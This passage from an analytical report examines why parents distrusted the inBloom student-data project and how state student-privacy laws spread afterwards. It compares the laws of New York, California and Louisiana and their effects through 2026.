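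Lopatin's legal answer was probably right, as the later court ruling suggests, but it did nothing to reassure people who were angry that the law gave them no choice. Jeff Alderson, who designed the technical side of New York's system, told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom alienated parents by repeatedly giving technical answers to emotional questions. His description is a little unfair to the parents, because "Why did nobody ask me?" is also a factual question, and nobody answered it.

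By then King understood that people would not trust inBloom's own assurances. On April 21 he asked the Gates Foundation for a letter from four or five leading independent privacy experts endorsing its approach, and his deputy, Ken Wagner, asked for statements from people inBloom was not paying. Haimson says no such letter arrived. A lawyer and a security consultant, both paid by the project, wrote statements supporting it. After reviewing inBloom's documents for four weeks, the consultant wrote that he had seen no significant risks that it had failed to reduce.

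### Snowden and Target

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records and internet data. In December the retailer Target disclosed that hackers had stolen data on 40 million customer accounts, a figure it later raised to about 70 million people. Bulger and colleagues treat these events as an important part of the background, and Fitzgerald said the Snowden story had taught people that harmless-looking information could add up to a detailed picture of someone's life.

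The Snowden reports can explain only part of the distrust, because six of inBloom's nine states had already backed out or were undecided by May 29, a week before the first reports appeared. Haimson's side already had other examples of privacy failures. In a May 15 letter to the Regents, Class Size Matters (2013) cited a data breach at the discount site LivingSocial, the News Corporation phone hacking, and Bloomberg journalists' monitoring of how clients used the company's terminals.

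The news after June probably made the opponents' case easier to follow. In October Stickland told *The New York Times* that inBloom was centralizing "massive metadata on children." Few parents would have used the word "metadata" before the Snowden reports. The Target data breach came too late to affect any state but New York, where the Assembly had passed its first two privacy bills months earlier.

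### Three explanations

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work offers an explanation of people's objections. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and a later book, she argues that people object when information moves in ways that break the norms of the setting in which they gave it, not whenever it moves. Judging a transfer means asking whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor told an employer.

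This theory fits most of the objections well. A mother tells a school about her son's disability so that his teachers can help him. Under inBloom, software companies could receive the same information, and an official would decide whether they did. The theory also explains why citing FERPA achieved so little. Under the law, a contractor can count as a "school official," but most parents see a software company as an outsider.

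Companies already held such records, and few parents had protested. Bates told Bulger's team she was surprised how little opponents knew about this. Contextual integrity can explain why people object once they learn of a transfer, but not how they come to learn of it. KQED's *What Will Happen to Big Data in Education* reported that the startup Clever also connected schools' records to outside software, and that 10,000 schools had adopted it without a public outcry. Unlike inBloom, Clever did not store the data itself, but in both cases outside companies received pupils' records. Clever had no famous sponsor and signed up schools without a national launch, so parents had much less reason to notice it.

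Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. For a school, that means better teaching, so the case for inBloom depended on evidence that its tools would improve children's learning, and inBloom had none to show.

Psychologist Paul Slovic's work on how people perceive risk bears on why reassurance failed. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 college students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and rate how far each of 45 news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic gave several reasons. Bad events are specific and visible, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. People also find bearers of bad news more credible, and those who distrust an organization avoid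 the contact that might change their minds.

inBloom's experience matches parts of this. One sentence in its privacy policy, that it could not guarantee security, did more harm than its encryption did good. But Slovic's asymmetry is about how trust is lost, and inBloom had little to lose. Haimson's complaint in 2012 was that parents did not trust the school district, and Streichenberger later said that parents and local school leaders often distrusted state officials. The distrust was older than inBloom, which inherited it by working through those officials. Nor was trust impossible to gain, since Olga Garcia-Kaplan, the data scientist and parent, moved from doubt to support as she learned more.

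Slovic found only one event that substantially raised his students' trust, the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down. Cahill refused to give a parent one seat on inBloom's board, which would have carried much less power.

The third explanation concerns how the distrust spread. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues (1988) argued that the public's response to a hazard depends on both the hazard and the people and institutions that pass on news of it. These "stations" pass on some facts and not others, and add their own meaning, so the public can become alarmed about a risk that experts consider small or overlook a large one. The effects can then spread to other companies and industries, or lead to new laws.

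The story followed this pattern closely as it moved from Haimson's blog to Ravitch's, then to Reuters, and then to the Tea Party's websites. At each step people added something from their own disputes, and a story about Murdoch became one about privacy and then one about federal control. The framework also explains why hardly anyone had reported on the practice before, though schools had passed children's records to companies for years.

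The framework's weakness is the word "amplification," which suggests that the campaign exaggerated the true risk. Nobody had measured the risk from inBloom, so researchers can use the framework to trace how concern grew but not to show that it grew too large.

### Was the distrust rational?

Bulger and colleagues concluded that inBloom failed largely because the public had little tolerance for risk and uncertainty and the project did not explain its benefits. Some of the people they interviewed criticized the opponents' reasoning. One said the campaign against inBloom "felt like anti-vaccination activism. Just fear." Stevenson said of her critics in Jefferson County, "It was not rational." Steven Hodas, who had run the New York City education department's Office of Innovation, thought opponents saw risk as a minefield rather than as uncertainty that can turn out well or badly.

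Haimson rejected this in *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data* (Herold, 2017). She said that anyone who assumes inBloom would have transformed education and been safer and more open than existing systems will of course find the parents irrational, and that all of those assumptions were "completely wrong." Bulger answered that "not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen," and that researchers should check whether people's fears are accurate. Bulger also said that most educational software in use at the time would have failed the checks that critics applied to inBloom, according to Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017).

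The study's account depends partly on whom it interviewed. Haimson was the only campaigner against inBloom among the 18 interviewees, although Mary Fox Alter, the Pleasantville superintendent, was also a critic. Most of the others had built the system, paid for it or planned to use it. Two of them, Hodas and James Peterson, also reviewed the study before publication.

The study discloses several of its authors' connections. Their institute, Data & Society, was receiving money from Microsoft and had received some from the Gates Foundation. One of the three authors, Patrick McCormick, had worked as a product manager for Public Consulting Group, which held a $31 million contract with New York for the data portal that inBloom was to support. The study states that no funder influenced the work, and nothing in it suggests otherwise. It also reports plenty that reflects badly on inBloom. But it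 is better evidence of how the project's supporters understood their defeat than of what parents were thinking.

Data & Society also published a rebuttal by Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of educational technology. In the essay, reprinted by Hack Education (2017), she argued that casting parents as emotional and the project's supporters as scientific belittled people who had good reasons for concern, including the phone hacking, the ARIS failure, the breaches and the Gates Foundation's influence over school policy. She also questioned how scientific the supporters were, noting that the benefits claimed for personalized learning were largely unproven.

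The vaccine comparison fails because inBloom's benefits were unproven. Large trials show that vaccines work, so a parent who refuses one gives up a known benefit to avoid a small risk. inBloom had no such trials, and an audit had found that few teachers used the system it most resembled. Parents who could not refuse, could not get their questions answered and had seen no evidence of a benefit had reason to oppose inBloom even if they thought disaster was unlikely. However, supporters were right that opponents seldom compared inBloom with the systems that would remain if it closed, some of which were less secure.

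Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, generalized the supporters' view in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015). They argued that fears about a new technology rise as privacy advocates, journalists and politicians publicize the worst that could happen, and fade once people use it and find that the harms do not occur. In the meantime, they argued, the fear can delay useful inventions or lead to bad laws. One of their examples was the portable camera, which alarmed people in the late nineteenth century.

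Parts of the inBloom story look like this, especially the false claims and the contrast with Clever. But fear can also fade because somebody acts on it. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had "instantaneous photographs" in mind when they wrote *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the article from which much of American privacy law grew. People therefore came to accept the camera while the country was developing rules for its use. Camera buyers had also chosen the device and could judge from experience whether it was worth having. New York's parents had no choice about inBloom, and it closed before any of them could learn whether it would have helped their children.

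## How fast did the distrust turn into law?

On April 1, 2014, just under 14 months after inBloom's launch, New York's legislature barred the state from giving pupils' records to companies like inBloom. The campaign took 32 months from Leonie Haimson's first article about the project, in August 2011, but for more than half of that time hardly anyone outside New York had heard of it. Oklahoma, which never joined inBloom, passed a broad student data law faster, in under four months in 2013. During 2014, lawmakers in 21 states passed at least one law on the subject.

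### The count

The fullest national figures come from the Data Quality Campaign, a Washington nonprofit that promotes the use of data in education. Starting in 2014, it reviewed each year's state bills that explicitly addressed student data privacy. The table below uses the group's *Student Data Privacy Legislation* (2015); *Student privacy legislative update* (2016), an October summary written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals; and *2017 State Legislation Highlights New Education Data Trends and Opportunities* (2017). The laws for 2013 come from a list kept by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

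| Year | Bills | States with a bill | Laws | States with a new law | Share of bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No reliable count | No figure | 3 | 3 | No figure |
| 2014 | 110 | 36 | 24 | 21 | 22% |
| 2015 | 182 | 46 | 28 | 15 | 15% |
| 2016 | 112 | 34 | 18 | 15 | 16% |
| 2017 | 93 | No figure | 18 | No figure | 19% |
| 2013–2017 | 503 | 49 | 94 | 41 | 19% |

The figure of 24 laws for 2014 is probably two too low. In August 2014 an interim review, the Data Quality Campaign's *State Student Data Privacy Legislation* (2014), counted 28 laws, but these included four pairs of companion bills (the same bill introduced in both chambers), so there were 24 distinct laws. Two California bills awaiting the governor's signature later became law, which makes 26, the number Deye (2016) gives in *Schools' Data Dilemma*. With 26, the yearly figures add up to 93, one short of the Campaign's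 total.

Subtracting the later years from the Campaign's total leaves six bills nationwide for 2013. That must be too low, since *Legislative-Advocacy Group's Model Bill Tackles Privacy of Student Data* (Herold, 2013) reports at least six pending in New York alone. Some accounts of 2017, including the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's, give 95 bills and 31 laws. *Privacy Concerns Dominate 2017 Student Data Legislation* (THE Journal, 2017) shows that those figures are for legislation on collecting and linking education data, which the Campaign counted separately.

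The number of student-data bills peaked in 2015, but the laws spread to new states fastest in 2014. According to the Data Quality Campaign's *New Analysis* (2016), 36 states passed a student-data law between 2014 and September 2016, and most of the states that passed laws in 2016 already had one.

After that the pace fell. The Future of Privacy Forum lists 14 laws for 2018 and 14 for the six years from 2020 to 2025. Its list has gaps, so the real drop may be smaller, but a slowdown was likely because few states were left without a law. Vermont, the last state where nobody had introduced a bill, passed one in 2020. By mid-2025 the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that advises on such laws, had counted almost 150 since 2014, in 47 states and Washington, DC. States are still adding laws. *Tech companies are selling kids' data* (Echelman, September 2026) reports a new California law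 that bars companies from training AI on student data, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* explains that it extends the state's protections to college students.

### Why states moved quickly

Forty-six of the 50 state legislatures met in 2014, and most sit for only a few months, so a sponsor has to get a bill through quickly. Oklahoma's law shows how quickly a bill can pass when it meets little opposition. LegiScan's *OK HB1989* (2013) lists the bill's first reading on February 4, 2013 and the governor's approval on May 29. The final votes were 88 to 2 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

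Support came from both parties. Ten of the Oklahoma bill's 11 sponsors were Republicans, while a Boston Democrat sponsored a Massachusetts bill to stop cloud companies from using student data commercially. In *State Lawmakers Ramp Up Attention to Data Privacy* (Ujifusa, 2014), Amanda Grosserode, a Kansas Republican who worked on her state's bill, said it had support "across the spectrum."

Legislators also had texts to copy. In September 2013, four months after Oklahoma's governor signed its law, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted a model bill that Herold found virtually identical. The next year, legislators in various states introduced 14 bills that took many of their provisions from Oklahoma's law. Five of the 14 became law, more than a third, compared with about a quarter of all bills in the same count.

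In 2015 legislators in 25 states introduced bills modeled on California's 2014 law on companies that run online services for schools, and ten became law before California's own took effect. By September 2017, 21 states had such a law, according to the Data Quality Campaign's *New Analysis* (2017). In January 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union, which had pressed for tighter rules in 2014, coordinated the announcement of privacy legislation in 16 states and Washington on a single day, according to IAPP's *Student Privacy Legislative Update* (2016).

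Copying made a bill easier to introduce but did not guarantee that it would pass. In 2014 Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and West Virginia all considered very similar bills that would have forbidden new commitments under Race to the Top and most spending on the states' longitudinal data systems. All four failed. So did 13 bills in 2015 against using student data for workforce planning, many of them worded identically. Legislators were willing to regulate student data but almost never to dismantle the databases that held it. In 2014 and 2015 they introduced 21 bills to defund longitudinal data systems and passed none.

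Those defeats suggest that the databases had effective defenders. Few groups organized against the new rules, because those with the most to lose tried to shape them instead. Brendan Desetti, of the Software and Information Industry Association, said in PBS's *States scramble to protect student data and privacy* that California's model made sense and that he hoped other states would stay close to it, since similar laws are easier for a company to follow. A Microsoft executive told Herold that the Oklahoma and ALEC bills did not go far enough in limiting student data to educational uses.

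The Data Quality Campaign preferred governance, its term for rules on who is responsible for data and how they must handle it, to bans on collecting or using particular data. Less than half of the 2014 bills contained governance provisions, compared with more than 80 percent in 2016, which the Campaign saw as progress. Haimson had been less impressed by the ALEC model, which she thought seemed designed to calm parents who did not know the issues well. She also questioned why it did not give families more say in how schools shared their children's information.

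States were slower to give parents a choice about their children's data. In 2014 legislators introduced 12 bills that would have let parents opt out of data collection or of sharing with vendors and testing groups. None passed, although Louisiana did enact a law requiring parents' consent for much sharing. In 2015, 13 new laws included such an opt-out. The Campaign opposed this trend, arguing that an opt-out often leaves parents to judge risks without the information they need. States acted within a year on security and public inventories of data, which the industry could accept, but took longer to offer the choice that New York's parents had asked for first.

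### Why Congress did not

Members of Congress tried as well. In 2015 they introduced three main bills, each with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor:

- Todd Rokita and Marcia Fudge proposed changes to FERPA that would give the federal government more power over vendors that misuse student data.
- Luke Messer and Jared Polis proposed a Student Digital Privacy and Parental Rights Act, which drew on California's law.
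- Steve Daines and Richard Blumenthal introduced a similar bill in the Senate, the SAFE KIDS Act.

None of the federal bills became law. Daines and Blumenthal spent months asking the Senate Commerce Committee to take up their bill, but in September 2016 the committee left it off its agenda. In its October summary that year, the Data Quality Campaign blamed limited interest among other senators, who had many other priorities, and continuing changes in state law. A year earlier, it had suggested that states might be passing fewer of their bills because they expected Congress to act, so Congress and the states may each have been partly waiting for the other.

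The sponsors in Congress were as bipartisan as those in the states, so support from both parties cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that Congress had fewer bills. States enacted about one bill in five, and at that rate all three federal bills would have failed about half the time. Congress also had no contract with inBloom to cancel, so it had less reason than New York's legislature to act by a particular date.

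The ten years since show more clearly that Congress is slow. FERPA and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers personal information about children under 13, are still the main federal laws on student data. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026) notes that critics find FERPA vague and full of loopholes. The Federal Trade Commission has amended its rule under the children's law, but Congress keeps failing to pass new privacy legislation for children, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

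Broader federal bills have also failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two attempts at a general privacy law. One cleared a House committee in 2022 but went no further, and the other collapsed in 2024 over whether people could sue companies themselves. By January 2026, 20 states had general consumer privacy laws in force. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, experts told Quinlan (2026) that Congress would almost certainly not pass a federal one this year.

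### Did inBloom cause the wave?

Bulger and colleagues wrote that inBloom "ignited" a public discussion that resulted in more than 400 state bills. Education Week reported this more cautiously, writing that inBloom's failures "helped prompt" the discussion. The bills in the table for 2014 through 2016 total 404, so by the stronger claim, inBloom led to every student privacy bill in the country over those three years.

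Oklahoma is the clearest evidence against it. Its bill had its first reading the day before inBloom launched. David Brumbaugh, the sponsor, told Deye that parents had been asking him what data schools gathered on their children and who could use it, and that he worried private companies in other states might receive it without parents' knowledge. Haimson's objection was similar, but Brumbaugh seems to have reached his without inBloom. News of inBloom may have helped the bill later, since legislators were still amending it in May. But the House had already passed it 87 to 0 on March 11, a week after the Reuters report that brought inBloom to national attention. Through ALEC, Oklahoma's law then became one of the main templates for the bills of 2014.

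The closure cannot have set off the wave of bills either. By April 15, 2014, six days before Streichenberger announced it, legislators in 32 states had taken up 83 student data bills, three-quarters of that year's total. The dispute over inBloom could have prompted them, but so could the Snowden revelations, ALEC's model bill or the Target data breach, which all came between the 2013 and 2014 sessions. Most legislators returned to work in January 2014 having heard about all of these, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

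In 2014, 27 of the 110 bills combined student privacy with provisions on state standards or tests, a sign that opposition to the Common Core was part of the motive. Grosserode thought worry about data in her state's communities might have begun with the Common Core, though she did not consider her own bill a Common Core bill. From late 2014, as California's model spread, legislators turned from state databases like the one New York had planned to the online services that pupils use in class. inBloom had little to do with the problems those services raised, and California had never been one of its partners.

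Another test is to compare inBloom's nine partner states with the other 41. Five of the nine (Colorado, Kentucky, Louisiana, New York and North Carolina) passed a student privacy law in 2014, as did 16 of the others. A random draw of 21 states would include about four of the nine, so being an inBloom partner made at most a small difference. Massachusetts, where a district had tested the system, is not on the Future of Privacy Forum's list. But this comparison can miss a real effect, because the news about inBloom was national and legislators in other states could read about it just as easily.

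inBloom probably did speed up some laws outside its own states by giving legislators a well-known example of what worried parents. How many is impossible to work out from the counts. In New York the connection is direct. David Albert of the state's school boards association told Herold in 2013 that the partnership with inBloom had taken concern about pupils' privacy "to a different level," and four months later the legislature wrote its ban to end that partnership.

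## What did the state laws require, and what happened when they took effect?

New York, California and Louisiana passed student-data laws in 2014, but the laws targeted different groups. New York's covered go-betweens like inBloom and school contractors in general. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) restricted companies that run online services for schools. Louisiana's Act 837 restricted schools, whose staff needed a parent's written consent for many disclosures and could go to jail for violating the law.

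| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Main exceptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 2-c | State education department | Giving student information to a company that stores it for dashboards | Public bodies; contracts that districts sign themselves | No penalty clause |
| New York, section 2-d | Contractors, districts and the department | Sale, marketing and any use the contract does not authorize | Disclosure with a parent's consent or under a legal order | Chief privacy officer and attorney general: civil penalties, bans of up to five years |
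| California, SOPIPA | Companies running online services made for schools | Targeted advertising, sale, profiling for non-school purposes | Improving the company's own service; de-identified data | Attorney general, through the unfair competition law |
| Louisiana, Act 837 | School staff, contractors and others with access | Giving out identifiable records without written consent | Contractors, auditors, transfers between schools | Prosecutors: fines or imprisonment |

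### New York

New York's legislature put the ban into the 2014 budget as Section 2-c of the state's Education Law. The text, published by the New York State Senate as *Release of student information to certain entities*, bars the education department from giving student information to a "shared learning infrastructure service provider." Such a provider is an organization that collects, stores or combines student information under an agreement with the department, so that dashboard companies can use it. The ban covers even data stripped of names, and the department must make sure that any such provider destroys the student information it already holds.

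The definition fits inBloom and very little else. It excludes public bodies and any company that stores the same records under a contract with a district. Legislators also gave districts the right to keep identifiable data out of such systems and to have it deleted, which inBloom had refused to Pearl River's superintendent. They gave parents no such right, although parents had asked for a choice before any district did.

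Section 2-d is much broader. It applies to any outside company or nonprofit that receives student data from a school, a district or the department under a written agreement (New York State Senate, *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information*, 2024). A contractor may use the records only for purposes its contract explicitly authorizes, and nobody may sell them or use them for marketing. The contractor must encrypt the records. It must also get a parent's written consent before sharing identifiable data with anyone not working on the contract, unless a law or court order requires the disclosure.

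A district can give the contractor records without parents' consent, but it must publish a "parents bill of rights" and, for every contract, explain what the data is for, where the contractor will store it and what will happen to it when the contract ends. Parents can inspect their child's record and complain about a breach, but section 2-d gives them no right to sue the district or the department. Districts may not send pupils' medical, criminal or biometric records to the state unless a law requires it.

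For a breach, a contractor faces a civil penalty of $5,000 or up to $10 for each person whose data it released, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. Other violations carry a penalty of up to $1,000 the first time and up to $10,000 after repeated offenses. The department's chief privacy officer can also bar a contractor from a district's data for up to five years and, if it acted knowingly or recklessly, from every district's data in the state. These bans are probably a greater threat to a company than the fines.

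### California

SOPIPA, which took effect on January 1, 2016, applies to anyone who runs a website, online service or app that was designed and marketed for schools and that the operator knows is used mainly for school purposes. It applies whether or not the operator has a contract with a school, so a free app that one teacher downloads is subject to the same rules as a product that a district buys under a negotiated contract.

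An operator may not sell pupils' information, show them targeted advertising, or use what it learns from them to target advertising elsewhere. It may not build a profile of a pupil except for school purposes. It must maintain reasonable security and delete a pupil's records if the school asks. The act does not let parents opt in or out, because its bans apply regardless of what a parent has agreed to.

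SOPIPA has broad exceptions. A company that buys an operator can keep the data if it follows the same rules, and operators can share information with their service providers and, under certain conditions, with researchers. General-audience websites fall outside the act even if teachers use them every day. The act does not designate an enforcer or set a penalty, so the attorney general has to rely on the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

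### Louisiana

John Schroder, the Republican who sponsored Act 837, told reporters that parents had driven it. According to FedScoop's *Are student privacy laws hurting students?*, the parents were worried about the data that vendors would get from Common Core tests and about Louisiana's participation in inBloom, which the state had left a year before the act passed.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1076* (2014), as enacted, lists 13 kinds of information that schools may not require, including religious beliefs, family income, gun ownership and Social Security numbers. From June 1, 2015, it also barred school staff from giving a pupil's identifiable information to school board members or "any other person or public or private entity." Staff could send the state education department only totals, ID numbers and records from which nobody could identify a pupil. Almost any other disclosure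 needed written authorization from a parent or an adult student.

However, the act has a large exception that lets a school board contract with a private company for "student and other education services" and transfer identifiable records to the company's computers without asking parents. The contract must cover security, audits, breaches and the disposal of data. inBloom's opponents had objected most to such transfers, and Louisiana's consent rule still allowed districts to make them. A state-run inBloom was no longer possible, because the state could not hold the identifiable records that such a system would need.

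Under the enrolled act, people who "knowingly and willingly" break the rules on contractors face a fine of up to $10,000, three years in prison, or both. Any other violation carries up to six months' imprisonment or a fine of up to $10,000, but not both. FedScoop reported that the heavier penalty applied to anyone who broke the law. The Louisiana Legislature's own summary, *Act No. 837*, is also slightly inaccurate, because it limits the heavier penalty to contractors and omits the requirement of knowledge.

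The lighter penalty was the relevant one for teachers and principals, and the act does not require intent for it. Read literally, the act made it a crime for a principal to give out a pupil's name by mistake.

### A reading app under each law

Suppose a school district contracts with a company to use its reading app in class. The company keeps each pupil's answers under the pupil's name. It notices that many pupils struggle with the same questions and wants to study the answers to write better questions.

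New York's section 2-c does not apply here, because the company has no agreement with the state to supply dashboards. Section 2-d, as the legislature wrote it, would probably let the company go ahead if the contract explicitly authorized the use. But the state's 2020 regulations, printed in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, forbid contractors to use identifiable information for any "commercial or marketing purpose." They define that to include using student data to "develop, improve or market products or services to students." They also forbid districts to permit such use, so a clause in the contract would not help.

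Student Privacy Compass, a website on student privacy law, noted that this definition could cover a wide range of practices. Read literally, it would stop the company from using answers linked to children's names to fix a confusing question for the children who had struggled with it. A lawyer for the company might reply that maintaining the app is part of the service the district bought. It would be safer to remove everything that could identify a child, since section 2-d protects only identifiable data.

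In California the company could use the answers with the names attached, because SOPIPA explicitly lets operators use information to maintain, develop and improve their own service. To improve a different product, the company would have to de-identify the answers. It would also have to check its contract, because a companion 2014 law requires districts' contracts to prohibit uses that they do not require or permit. If the improvement meant training an AI model, the state's September 2026 law on AI training would also apply.

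In Louisiana, the answer also depends on the contract, because Act 837 forbids anyone to process student data for a "commercial purpose" unless a contract for services provides otherwise. Improving a product that the company sells is probably a commercial purpose, so the district would have to agree to it in writing, but parents would not have to consent. If the company went ahead without the district's agreement, the people responsible could be prosecuted.

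Schroder's law, which carries prison sentences, permits something that New York's regulations, which carry modest fines, appear to forbid. He called it the strictest in the country, and it may have been for a school that wanted to share a list of names, but it was considerably looser than New York's for a software company with a well-drafted contract.

### Yearbooks, honor rolls and football programs

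Louisiana's schools began to worry months before Act 837's ban on sharing students' personally identifiable information took effect. The act counts a full name as such information, along with any two details that together could identify a child. "How are you going to have a yearbook?" asked Wes Watts, the superintendent in West Baton Rouge. Others wondered whether they could still post the name of the student of the month or show football players' heights and weights on a screen.

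*The Emergence of Data Privacy Conversations and State Responses* (Anderson, 2019) reports that James Downs, the lawyer for the Rapides Parish school board, told its education committee that he did not see how schools could function under Act 837. Anderson worked for the Data Quality Campaign, which opposed laws of this kind, but the superintendents and lawyers she quotes had no such position and were responsible for carrying out the law. The text supported their reading, since it had no exception for publishing children's names in a local newspaper's honor roll.

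There is more evidence that Louisiana's law caused fear and paperwork than that it stopped schools from producing yearbooks. Laurie Dechery, a lawyer for Lifetouch, which photographed pupils at about 600 Louisiana schools, said she had not heard that the law was preventing school photography. It did slow contract negotiations. School leaders described spending countless hours persuading hundreds of vendors to sign privacy terms, and a Louisiana Legislature fiscal note records $1 million in funding to implement the act.

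Some of that work went beyond what the act required. FedScoop reported that schools needed parents' annual permission to give data to companies such as Scholastic to track pupils' reading, but the act's contractor exception allowed this without permission. The act's annual form covered only college admission and financial aid. Schools facing criminal penalties under a new and confusing law had good reason to collect signatures they might not need, so the law was stricter in practice than its text.

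Schroder said it would be "ridiculous" for a law to keep schools from hanging a named pupil's artwork in a hallway, and that he had not intended this. In 2015 he sponsored amendments that became Act 228. He wrote on Facebook that school boards had asked him for language making clear that schools could display art, publish newsletters and call out names at assemblies.

The enrolled amendments, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 718* (2015), mention none of those things. The passage that schools relied on lets school employees, and others the superintendent authorizes, see records as needed for their duties, under a policy that the local school board adopts. Anderson takes this to mean that districts could permit any sharing they saw fit. But the wording fits school staff much better than the public, because a parent reading a newsletter is not performing a duty.

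School boards were unsure what the law allowed. LeJeune reported in *Students’ ‘right to privacy’ laws continue to cause confusion* that two weeks before the ban was due to start, the Acadia Parish board still did not know whether it could release honor rolls or team lists. Some groups thought the new wording let boards decide what to share without parents' consent, and others thought it did not. The board put off its decision. Other districts wrote long policies, and some met with juvenile courts to work out how to keep cooperating.

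Act 228 also moved the start of the ban from June 1 to August 1, 2015, and let districts send older records to the state to correct past reports. It added a rule forbidding contractors to use student data for predictive modeling meant to limit a student's opportunities.

The legislature also amended a related law at the same time. Act 677, passed in 2014, had required districts to post their data-sharing contracts online, with a list of the information each company received. Schroder complained that this gave hackers a map of the districts' systems, though Anderson cites no attack that used one. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 228 (HB 718)* (2015), districts now had to keep the contracts at their main office instead, where parents could read them in person, while the state continued to post its own online.

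### Scholarships and research

The state had used its database to find and contact pupils who qualified for a college scholarship program. Under Act 837, schools could send pupils' names, Social Security numbers and transcripts to the state's financial aid office and Louisiana colleges only if a parent signed a form. The form had to warn parents, in bold type, that refusing could delay or prevent admission and financial aid.

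Most parents who failed to sign had no objection. Lacey Bueche, the technology supervisor for schools in Pointe Coupee Parish, said the main problem was parents who never returned the form. "That's an automatic denial," she said, and teachers had already visited homes to collect signatures. The opt-in rule therefore harmed, among others, children whose parents were busy, had moved or never saw the letter. Anderson argues that vulnerable pupils probably felt the effects most, which is plausible, but she gives no count of pupils who lost aid.

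Act 228 reduced the problem by letting parents sign once instead of every year. Their consent lasted until they withdrew it in writing, and the school had to remind them annually that they could do so.

The effect on research is harder to measure. In June 2015, before Louisiana's ban on sharing began, the economist Susan Dynarski warned that states restricting research risked "turning out the lights" on inequality in their schools. Under the ban, the state could still receive records without names, and each pupil kept the same ID number throughout school, so researchers could probably still compare schools and follow progress from year to year. Matching those records to college or employment records would have been harder, because universities and employers don't use the school ID numbers.

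John White, Louisiana's state superintendent, said the state would have to purge its databases of nearly everything that identified a child. Anderson adds that the state could no longer report on individual pupils, which made it harder to give teachers data tools. inBloom had promised teachers such tools, and the law now made it difficult for Louisiana to build them itself.

### Louisiana turns back from consent

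Since then Louisiana has relaxed several of the act's restrictions to connect school records with college and employment records. In 2025 its legislators wanted to know whether the job credentials that pupils earn in high school lead to good jobs. Schools already collected the Social Security numbers of pupils working toward a diploma, but only with permission, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 187 (HB 373)* (2025). Act 187 removed the need for permission, took Social Security numbers off the list of information that schools may not require, and had the numbers sent to the state to be matched with employment data.

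A broader change took effect on November 30, 2026, under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 632* (2026), now Act 661. Schools must give the state education department the name, birth date and Social Security number of every high school student. The department passes this information to a policy center at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, which runs a research database linking education, employment and criminal justice records. Parents can opt out when they register their child, but if they do nothing, the law treats them as having agreed. Twelve years earlier, Louisiana had required a signature before a school could send the same details to a scholarship office.

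The new law has safeguards that inBloom's critics might have welcomed. It bans selling the data and requires the center to store names, birth dates and Social Security numbers separately from everything else and use them mainly to match records. However, it also narrowed a limit on research, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 661 (HB 632)* (2026). Researchers previously could not work on data containing any personally identifiable information, but now the ban covers only names, birth dates and Social Security numbers.

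The Louisiana Legislature's *HB632* (2026) records that the House passed the bill 100 to 0 and the Senate 35 to 0. The unanimous votes suggest that legislators no longer feared a campaign like the one that drove Louisiana out of inBloom. They do not show that parents approve, since the first opt-outs under the law can only have begun recently.

Another bill that year, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 394* (2026), concerned LA GATOR, a state program that pays private school tuition. It would have let a parent sign a limited waiver of rights under Act 837 and FERPA. The education department could then have given the child's name, birth date, grade and eligibility, along with the parent's contact details, to the private company that managed the program and to the chosen school. The bill was meant to speed up tuition payments so that children did not lose their places while the paperwork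 went through.

The bill would have let parents revoke the waiver in writing and allowed the company to use the data only to run the program. Act 837 already let parents authorize a district to share their child's records, and the bill would have offered a similar choice for records held by the state. The bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *SB394* (2026), did not advance after it was referred to the Senate's education committee on March 9.

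### New York's six-year wait

New York banned inBloom quickly but then took almost six years to finish the rules for everyone else. Section 2-d required the education commissioner to write regulations on security and complaints. *Data Privacy*, a memo from the department's chief privacy officer (Akinyemi, 2017), gives the law's effective date as April 1, 2015, while a 2020 department paper gives it as April 2014. The chief privacy officer did not set up an advisory council to help draft the regulations until 2017.

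According to *Proposed Adoption of Part 121 to the Regulations of the Commissioner* (D'Agati, 2020), the department held 14 public forums, published a draft in January 2019 and revised it twice after comments from parents, teachers, school administrators and the technology industry. The regulations took effect on January 29, 2020. They adopted a national cybersecurity standard for districts, required annual privacy training for employees who handle the data, and required every district to name a data protection officer. They also made clear that a "click-wrap" agreement, in which a user accepts a company's terms by clicking a button, counts as a contract under section 2-d.

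Even without the regulations, Section 2-d limited contractors to the purposes in their contracts and set penalties. But until 2020, districts had no state security standard to meet, and there was no official definition of the "commercial" uses that the parents bill of rights described as forbidden.

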